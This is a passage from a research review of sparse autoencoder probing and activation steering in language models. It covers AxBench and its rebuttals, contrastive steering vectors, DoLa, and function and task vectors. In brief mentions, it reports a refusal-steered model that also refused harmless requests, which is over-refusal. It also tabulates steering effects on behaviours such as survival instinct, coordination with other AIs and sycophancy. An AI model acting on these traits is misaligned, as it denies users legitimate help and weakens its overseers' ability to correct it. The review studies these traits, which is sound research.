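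Some of the loss occurs before anyone selects features. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE had discarded relevant information. For the rest of the loss, which is harder to explain, Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may represent the right concepts badly, or that it may represent misleading cues just as well as useful ones.

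The baseline scored 0.999, so the SAE could at best match it on this task. The study is also not fully independent of the one on 113 datasets, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The team called its probing results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. These results and other groups' negative results on unlearning and steering together led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. It still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, such as exploring unexplained failures.

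Newer designs have not yet overturned this finding. Wang's team trained another passage-level SAE to predict the neighbouring passage, and it sorted arXiv papers from later years into eight subject areas with 82.9% accuracy, the best result among the SAEs they compared. But this comparison was between types of SAE, so it doesn't show whether SAEs beat probes on raw activations, which is what the 2025 studies tested.

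### A wrong label, a narrower feature or no added value

A negative result in any of these studies can mean several things, and each interpretation needs different evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends testing a feature's description on new examples and against similar features. For a claim that a feature predicts well, it recommends comparing the feature with baselines that had the same supervision.

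Sometimes only the label is wrong. One feature in Gemma-2-9B identified examples about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A better label would solve the problem. Another feature fires on both "coffins" and "coffeeshop", and it also needs a new label.

Other features are real but detect something narrower than their names suggest. A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms recognised the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations. When Kantamneni's team tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was always less active than in English, and it didn't fire on the French version at all. It detects an English phrase, whereas Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge in several languages. Most of the failed reasoning features probably fit this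 pattern too, since they respond consistently to a style of writing that often accompanies reasoning.

A feature's name may fit only its strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside reader, estimates by eye from one of Anthropic's graphs that under 10% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations are strong enough for the name to apply. Even this rough estimate is a reason to test weak activations before using a feature as a detector.

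A correctly labelled feature may still add nothing to a supervised probe, and whether it adds anything can depend on which examples one counts. One feature in Gemma-2-9B fires on ungrammatical sentences, and it flagged many that the grammar dataset CoLA lists as correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample, so the feature had exposed a real fault in the data. Logistic regression on raw activations also exposed such errors. On the mislabelled sentences alone, the single feature was considerably more accurate than the logistic regression, perhaps because the regression had more freedom to fit the wrong labels.

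While preparing its data, the DeepMind team similarly found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences, which probably also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAEs. Kantamneni's team found the same kind of accidental difference by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and reading the places where it responded most. That method needs labelled examples to train the probe, whereas a feature might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. Comparisons on labelled datasets can't measure how often that happens.

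## Steering with dictionary features

A feature can be a poor detector and still be useful for steering. When Ronge and colleagues amplified the coffee feature that fires on "coffins", Llama 3.1 wrote fluently about coffee. Examples like this one and the Golden Gate Bridge feature show that some features steer a model as their labels suggest, but not how many do or whether a simple instruction would work better. Researchers have argued about both questions since 2024, mostly using one benchmark.

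### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) a few months after the bridge demonstration. Durmus and colleagues turned 29 features related to social bias up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the effects on the model's biases and general ability. In one example in the appendix, they asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, some of its completions used "she" and others used "he".

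Steering strengths between about −5 and 5 left general ability mostly intact, while stronger settings damaged it. The features also had off-target effects, changing behaviour their labels did not mention. A feature for neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions without harming text quality.

An outside team found similar side effects in a different model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to refuse harmful requests more often. The steered model also refused harmless requests more often and did worse on general benchmarks.

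### How AxBench scores a steered answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared feature steering with its alternatives in *AXBENCH*, using two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept came with a feature that supposedly represented it. For each concept, the steered model answered ten instructions drawn at random from Alpaca-Eval, a general collection.

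A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: how well it included the concept (C), how closely it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later disputed the benchmark's conclusion, give an example of each case in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They steered Gemma with an alcohol feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for the instruction, so the overall score was 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5. With a China feature, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it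 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so the overall score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

Each answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.19 means that at least 81% of the answers scored 0.

Wu and colleagues compared these methods, among others:

- For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, which the team placed before the request.
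- LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights on example answers that contain the concept. LoReFT instead trains a small change to the activations.
- ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it.
- Difference of means adds a contrastive steering vector built from 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it.
- SAE steering adds the decoder direction of the feature with the matching label.

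The team used five of the ten instructions to choose a steering strength for each concept and the other five to score that strength. The table gives the average scores for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
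| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting performed far better than the other methods, which is unsurprising for models trained to follow instructions. Difference of means clearly beat SAE features in layer 20, but by only 0.018 in layer 31.

The last row controls for supervision. SAE steering needed no labelled examples, while the trained methods used up to 144 per concept. Wu and colleagues therefore also used the labelled examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept. This didn't improve steering, so either the dictionary had no good steering feature for most concepts, or how well a feature detects a concept is a poor guide to how well it steers towards it.

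### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench's poor result came partly from its choice of features. They distinguished input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence what the model writes next.

Both of their measures start from a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most. To get the list, they multiply the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its last activations into predictions, a technique called the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

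(1 − r/V) · p

Here p is the token's probability and r is its rank among the V tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unsteered model. It is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its listed tokens are forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Few features scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model and high output scores of the last third.

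Arad and colleagues then reran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features above a given output score.

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, as published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Rerun, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The reported improvement of nearly threefold compares the last row with the first. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered run, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 but only 1.2 in layer 31, where most of the improvement was present before selection.

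They suggest two possible reasons for the higher unfiltered scores. The rerun used new instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released the ones sampled for each concept, and ratings from an outside language model can be unstable. The new instructions also came from a different mix of sources, including a set of school mathematics problems for mathematical concepts. The rerun used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, whereas Wu and colleagues had used an OpenAI model.

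The order of averaging may matter as well. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers, then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 2 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Under the original rule both score 0, so the average is 0. Under the new rule the average ratings are 1, 2 and 1, and the score is 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so the rerun's scores are not on the same scale as the published ones.

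This weakens the claim that selected features are competitive with supervised methods, because Arad and colleagues took those methods' scores from the AxBench paper. The scores also cover different concepts. Removing a feature removes its concept from the test, so the filtered SAE score covers only some of the 500 concepts, while the LoRA score covers all of them. LoRA might also score higher if it were tested only on the remaining concepts.

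The filter still helps find features that steer well, but it is less useful for steering towards one particular concept, because it can reject that concept's feature without supplying a better one.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the features. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary, they computed the fraction of a post's tokens on which it fired. If that fraction exceeded a threshold, the feature counted as predicting the tag. They scored each pair of feature and tag by

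2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that the feature correctly matches to the tag, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, w is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped rare tags and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs.

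Jørgensen and Hansen clamped each feature in Gemma-2-9B at values from 100 to 575 and chose the best value for that feature by cross-validation on 20 instructions. Their paper presents this as a change from AxBench, which it describes as using one strength for all features. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues had also chosen a strength for each concept, but they tuned it on only five instructions. A strength that succeeds on 20% of instructions will score 0 on all five about a third of the time, compared with about 4% of the time on the 15 tuning instructions that Jørgensen and Hansen used in each round.

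On several forums, the selected features came close to LoRA's published scores, which were about 0.6, or three to four times the published SAE scores. The paper plots its averages but does not give the numbers. Prompting still scored clearly higher. The results were similar in layer 17 and on the four forums the two researchers had not used to tune their method.

Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their original automatic labels and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's, so better tuning does not explain the gain. This result supports the low published figure and suggests that the much higher unfiltered scores of Arad and colleagues came from their scoring. It also suggests that clamping instead of adding a direction makes little difference.

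Part of the gain comes from the change in concepts. AxBench's concepts are automatically generated descriptions, such as code that contains syntax errors, while many Stack Exchange tags are single words, such as "China", "dinosaur" or "alcohol". Prompting also scored higher with the tags, possibly because they are simpler. LoRA would probably have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on them.

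Simpler concepts explain only part of the improvement. When the judge rated only whether an answer included the concept, features with the new labels did almost as well as prompting, whereas features with automatic labels had trailed much further behind. The features chosen by the new method also steered better than random ones, even when both kept their automatic labels. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so in this study a feature's ability to detect a concept was a fairly good guide to how well it steered.

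Jørgensen and Hansen's result seems to contradict the AxBench control, in which choosing features by detection brought no gain. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and ignore tags that had no good feature.

The judge also appeared to make mistakes. When steered with a feature for cavalry, the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" to include a hungry horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Such mistakes have a large effect because any 0 makes the overall score 0. In a small trial, students tended to rate some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

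Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer a second model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, well with this method and the Llama Scope dictionaries. The coffee examples show that some Llama Scope features work in the base model, so it is unclear whether the poor results came from the choice of features, the steering strengths or the chat training.

### Whether interpretability predicts steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's automated interpretation and its steering performance with AxBench on 100 concepts.

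Kendall's rank coefficient between the SAEs' rankings for interpretability and steering was 0.298. This coefficient is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The link was strongest in sparse dictionaries. At an L0 of about 50, the two measures agreed on 77% of pairs, compared with 39% at an L0 of 520. With 15 SAEs at each level, only the result at 50 is clearly different from chance. These are averages over whole dictionaries, so they don't show how well a single feature's label score predicts its effect.

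Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) help explain why the link is weak. In *From Input to Output*, they built an AI agent that separately describes what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. Both descriptions passed the team's tests for 215 features in Gemma-2-2B, and for 70.7% of these features the two descriptions had different meanings. Automated interpretation scores test only the description of what activates a feature.

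Most of these differences were mild. One feature responds to tourism and promotes names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, so steering with it might still produce text about tourism. Only about 7% of the features had no established connection between their two descriptions. One of those responds to the word "progress" and promotes British words such as "whilst".

### Retests of the output score

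Wang and colleagues also tested the output score against a selection method of their own. Their method amplifies a feature and measures how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changes:

C = −(log p₁ + … + log p_k) / k

Here p₁ to p_k are the k highest next-token probabilities. The method favours features that change C most in either direction, regardless of what they are supposed to mean.

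| Model | No selection | Output score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

In this retest, selecting features by output score raised steering scores by 71% to 80% over a baseline from the same experiment. This is better evidence for selection than the threefold figure, because the scoring stayed the same.

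The evidence for the new method is less clear. The abstract reports an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Wang and colleagues also grouped features by the size of the change, tested how well each group steered the model, and kept the best group for each SAE. This probably makes the method look better than it is.

The abstract also reports that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection. However, the link the team measured, −0.07, was between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so this figure doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected features.

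Liu, Li and colleagues got a worse result for the output score. They used 500 AxBench pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and kept the generated answers fixed, so only the feature selection changed. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, selection with their agent's descriptions beat the output score by 30.5% and no selection by 23.2%, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no selection. Wang and colleagues had used layer 12 of the same model, with their own dictionaries and one subset size for each SAE. These differences could explain the conflict, and the output score's benefit may depend on the layer and the cut-off.

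All these tests used one feature at a time. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that combine many features, chosen by how differently they behave on contrasting examples. Xu Wang and Difan Zou also worked on the 90-SAE study. Adding more features improved steering at first, then stopped helping or made it worse. The team also built 32 alternative sets by keeping the 50 top-ranked features and replacing the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets beat the original 100. A few would do so by luck if features in those ranks were about equally useful, so the result is weak evidence that any particular replacement was better.

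The paper's own method adds features whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones, in case a concept has split into several features. The gains were mostly small. On the detoxification task, the largest was from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, while the result with the same base method in Gemma-2-2B rose from 73.77% to 73.79%.

Their comparison with contrastive steering vectors is more relevant to the dispute. These vectors use the same kind of labelled data but no dictionary. Even without the new method, all four ways of choosing features beat the contrastive vector in five of six combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the task of resolving conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge. These results reverse the AxBench ranking, although some of the gains on sentiment came with less fluent text.

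### What changed between the studies

The AxBench retests differ in more than their choice of features.

| Study | Features | Concepts | Instructions used to set strength | Labelled data for the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main SAE test | One per concept, unselected | Automatic labels | 5 per concept | None |
| Arad and colleagues | High output score | Automatic labels that passed the filter | 5 per concept | None |
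| Jørgensen and Hansen | 50 best matches per forum | Stack Exchange tags | 15 at a time per feature | Tagged posts |
| Wang and colleagues | Best group by change in confidence | Automatic labels that passed the filter | 5 per concept | None |

None of these results contradicts Templeton and colleagues' examples of features that steer Claude, and two outside teams have found features that steer Gemma 2. The AxBench result and Jørgensen and Hansen's test of random features both count against the broader claim that a feature picked by its automatic label will steer as the label describes. Jørgensen and Hansen's main result shows that better labels and a free choice of concepts can fix much of this problem.

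Nobody has yet shown that selected SAE features match fine-tuning, because neither rebuttal scored LoRA on its own set of concepts. That experiment would be simple, and would need the same judge and order of averaging for both methods. Prompting led in every AxBench comparison that included it.

Templeton and colleagues had also conceded that steering vectors made from more data might match or beat clamping. In AxBench, which used 144 examples per concept, they did, at least against features picked by label. The results of Liu, Wang and Zou suggest that a dictionary can still improve on a contrastive vector when its features are selected using the same labelled data.

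## Steering vectors tested on more behaviours and more models

The early evidence for contrastive steering vectors consists mostly of average effects. A vector can raise the average probability of the desired answer while lowering it on many individual questions. Later teams counted how often this happens and tested the vectors on more behaviours and models.

### Seven behaviours in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues called their method contrastive activation addition, or CAA. The table gives their full multiple-choice results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The results are the average probability the model assigned to the answer that shows the behaviour.

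| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Subtracting the vector worked for all seven behaviours and adding it worked for six. Results were somewhat different when GPT-4 rated free text from the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the sycophancy vector increased sycophancy from 0.58 to 1.26, while the refusal vector left the average rating at 4.62. The table's results come from a larger model, so the answer format may not be the only reason for the difference.

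The team also reported that steering had no significant effect on general knowledge, measured with MMLU benchmark questions cut down to two options. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But guessing would give 0.50, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which produced the lowest score, removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

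### Forty datasets, question by question

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), none of whom had worked on the original paper, ran the first broad retest in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied CAA to 40 datasets, mostly questions written by a language model about a model's personality and views. They used Llama 2 Chat (7 billion parameters) and added a second model, Qwen 1.5 Chat (14 billion).

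They measured behaviour with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They recorded m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is the "steerability". If m is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to promote, and Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. (A push in the wrong direction need not be strong enough to change the model's answer.)

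Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Corrigibility, one of the original seven behaviours, was among the most steerable. The questions about immediate reward, another of the seven, fell into two clusters that responded differently to the same vector.

Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. In many datasets the vector worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", or better for one letter than for the other, even though the team had balanced the answers in the training data. Suppose a vector raises the logit of the desired answer by 1 and also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, whatever the question. Then m rises by 3 when the desired answer is "Yes" and falls by 1 when it is "No". If the two answers are equally common, the average effect is +1, but m falls on half of the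 questions. Such biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one of the two models tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The evidence for this is limited, because they compared only two models and gave both the same questions in the same format.

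To test transfer, the team built vectors from plain prompts and applied them to prompts that also told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. The datasets stayed in roughly the same order of steerability, with a rank correlation between plain and changed prompts of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering had a weaker effect on average with the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, although the correlation between difference in behaviour and success of transfer was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This pattern is a drawback because people usually want steering when the model doesn't already behave as they wish.

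### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some datasets produce better vectors. They used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model, with 250 training and 500 test questions per dataset. They measured a vector's effect by the change in m when they added the vector once at full strength, and its reliability by the share of questions on which m fell.

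Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This confirms the earlier finding for Llama 2 but adds no evidence about other models. The two teams were also connected, since Joschka Braun and Daniel Tan had both worked on a 2024 review, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*. It criticises researchers for training and testing most steering methods on datasets made for those methods.

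Braun and colleagues tried seven formats for the training prompts, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or an answer letter already filled in. None was clearly best, and with each format steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of questions. More training data would probably not help either, because when the team drew a new sample of 200 to 500 examples, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the old one.

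Two properties of the training activations did predict success. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each training pair. The other is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. The team projected every activation onto the line between the two group means and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means along that line, and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. If the activations in each group are also normally distributed, about 2% of them lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% do. Datasets with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger effects and fewer reversals.

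In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that is a longer version of the study, Braun (2025) argues that a single straight direction is too simple to capture many behaviours. That would explain the overlap, but so would a dataset whose questions mix several behaviours, as Tan's team had suggested. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need a cleaner dataset for the same behaviour or a more flexible steering method that works where the vector fails.

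Two studies in 2026 extended the search for predictors of steerability to newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six chat models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the activations within the two groups. It correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and at 0.69 to 0.82 within each model. The correlation was still 0.74 when they controlled separately for differences between datasets and between layers.

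A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation. Some of the correlation could be mechanical, because a longer vector raises the ratio and also gives a bigger push at the same strength. But length is unlikely to be the main reason, because average agreement, which ignores length, did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. The predictor applies to a dataset's average steerability, so a user still would not know which individual questions will go wrong.

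Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used the logit lens to predict how well steering would work. The predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens finds the correct next token at a given layer. Billa built 24 sets of simple factual prompts, each with two balanced answers and a consistent template, and measured how much steering raised the probability of a target answer. The rank correlation across the sets between the best layer's logit-lens accuracy and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 in the five models tested. Accuracy and steering effects were both high for continents and low for odd and even numbers.

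These correlations are higher than Bhattarai and Alhanai's, but they hold under narrower conditions. The correlation was only 0.18, and not statistically significant, on sets that differed in format and number of possible answers. The prompts also concern facts with one-word answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens recovered none of these facts at the middle layer, and steering there had no effect. But Panickssery and colleagues had their best results near the middle of Llama 2, and Billa found that a refusal vector worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model. The logit lens may therefore be a good guide to steering for facts but a poor one for behaviours.

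### DoLa and the length of an answer

In the widest test across models, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) ran three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on only a few models.

One of the three, DoLa, is not a steering vector. It leaves the activations alone and changes how the model chooses its next token. Its inventors assumed that factual knowledge enters the predictions in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be correct. At each step DoLa reads a prediction from an earlier layer with the logit lens, choosing the layer that disagrees most with the final one. It then scores each token by

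score = log(final probability / earlier probability)

DoLa gives a score of 3.0 to a token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2, but only 0.7 to one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so it ranks the first token higher even though the second has the higher final probability. A cutoff, α, removes tokens with a low probability.

The original evaluation of DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, summed DoLa's scores over the tokens of each answer as if they were log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer answer normally gets a lower total. DoLa's scores were positive, so each extra token raised the total, which favoured the correct answer whenever it was the longest. Da Silva and colleagues corrected this by converting the scores into proper probabilities before summing their logarithms.

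The table shows the results for Llama 7B. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model ranks the one correct answer first. MC2 is the share of probability the model gives to correct answers when a question has several, and MC3 measures whether correct answers rank above wrong ones.

| Llama 7B on TruthfulQA | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DoLa | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| DoLa, original scoring | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
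| DoLa, corrected scoring | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Without DoLa, constant added to every token's score | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The last row is a control, in which the team made all of the plain model's scores positive and added 20 to each. This change favours long answers and adds no information about facts, yet it reproduced nearly all of the published gain. With correct scoring, DoLa still improves Llama 7B, but its MC2 gain is about half as large.

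The team tested nine other models, and only Pythia 6.9B clearly improved, from 0.37 to 0.52 on MC2. In the other eight, MC2 rose by at most about 0.01, and in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 it fell from 0.63 to 0.46. On FACTOR, a test of choosing the correct continuation of a news text, only Llama 7B improved by more than a point, from 58% to 63%.

These results use the settings with the best MC1, which the team picked on the test questions themselves, giving DoLa an advantage. With the strictest cutoff the team tried, MC2 rose from 0.40 to 0.51 in OLMo 7B and from 0.43 to 0.51 in Llama 2 7B, while MC1 fell slightly in OLMo and from 0.29 to 0.24 in Llama 2. Judging by MC2 alone would therefore show a gain on these models, but the lower MC1 means they put the correct answer first less often.

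Da Silva and colleagues suspect that the assumption behind DoLa is wrong for most models. They found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an early one does little to identify the correct answer.

### Vectors that replace worked examples

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, such as a few countries with their capitals. The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to compress those examples into one vector, so that the model can do the task without the examples in its prompt.

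A function vector is built from the outputs of attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer. Researchers average each head's output over many ten-example prompts, then add up the averages for the heads that contribute most to the task. They add the result, at a chosen strength, to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples. For a task vector, they record the entire activation at one layer of a five-example prompt and use it to replace the activation in the new prompt.

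The team tested function vectors on all 36 models and task vectors on 29, using 11 tasks that included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation between English and four other languages. For each model and task, the team compared accuracy with the vector to accuracy with five examples in the prompt. If five examples give 80% accuracy, a vector has to reach 72% to recover 90% of that.

| Method | Recovered at least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
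|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The percentages are shares of all model–task pairs, and they are optimistic. For the middle row, the team tried every combination of eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and all layers (about 2,000 combinations in a model with 32 layers) and kept the best score on 50 word pairs. A user who had to choose the settings on other data would probably do worse.

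Function vectors are based on the idea that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. This holds for GPT-J but not for language models in general. In GPT-J, the model that the inventors of function vectors had studied most closely, 2 of the 448 heads gave nearly the full effect on the capitals task. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the vector had no effect on the same task until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

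The failures don't follow a simple pattern. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Instruction training made function vectors work better on average and task vectors worse. The team also compared the models' architectures and found no difference that separated successes from failures. They did not test CAA, so these results do not show how well it would work on the same models.

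### Whether a working vector is the model's own direction

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different vectors produce the same behaviour, so a vector that makes a model more polite doesn't necessarily represent politeness in the model. The objection also applies to experiments that inject a "concept" into a model and test whether the model can detect it.

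They start from three premises:

- The model's outputs change smoothly with its activations, so a small push has a roughly linear effect.
- The prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait.
- Steering at the chosen layer can affect the output at all.

Under the first premise, adding αv changes the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J measures how much each logit responds to each activation coordinate. If a direction n has no effect on the logits (Jn = 0), then v + n steers exactly as v does. For example, if there are three coordinates and the output depends only on the first two, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) have identical effects, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41.

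The conclusion also requires that such an n exists, which the first three premises don't guarantee. In Llama 3.1 8B, J has about 128,000 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 columns. A matrix with so many more rows than columns can easily have no such direction. J also varies from prompt to prompt, and Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they give the same output on every prompt, so n would have to leave the output unchanged on all of them. They argue that in practice most directions have very little effect, but that claim needs to be tested experimentally.

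The researchers' estimate of how many directions are inert does not settle the question. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that these varied noticeably in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B. But 200 prompts can't yield more than 200 such directions, so at least 95% would have looked inert in any model of this width. The printed shares of inert directions, 94% for Llama and 86% to 88% for Qwen2.5-3B, also don't match the paper's formula; they fit a division by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions. More importantly, steering along a direction in which activations vary little may still change the output. The researchers concede that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same ones that have no effect on the output.

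In the main experiment, they steered both models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added to v. Classifiers scored the texts. The average Cohen's d between the two versions was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. With 100 prompts per version, chance would produce an average of about 0.11, so the random vector made no detectable difference.

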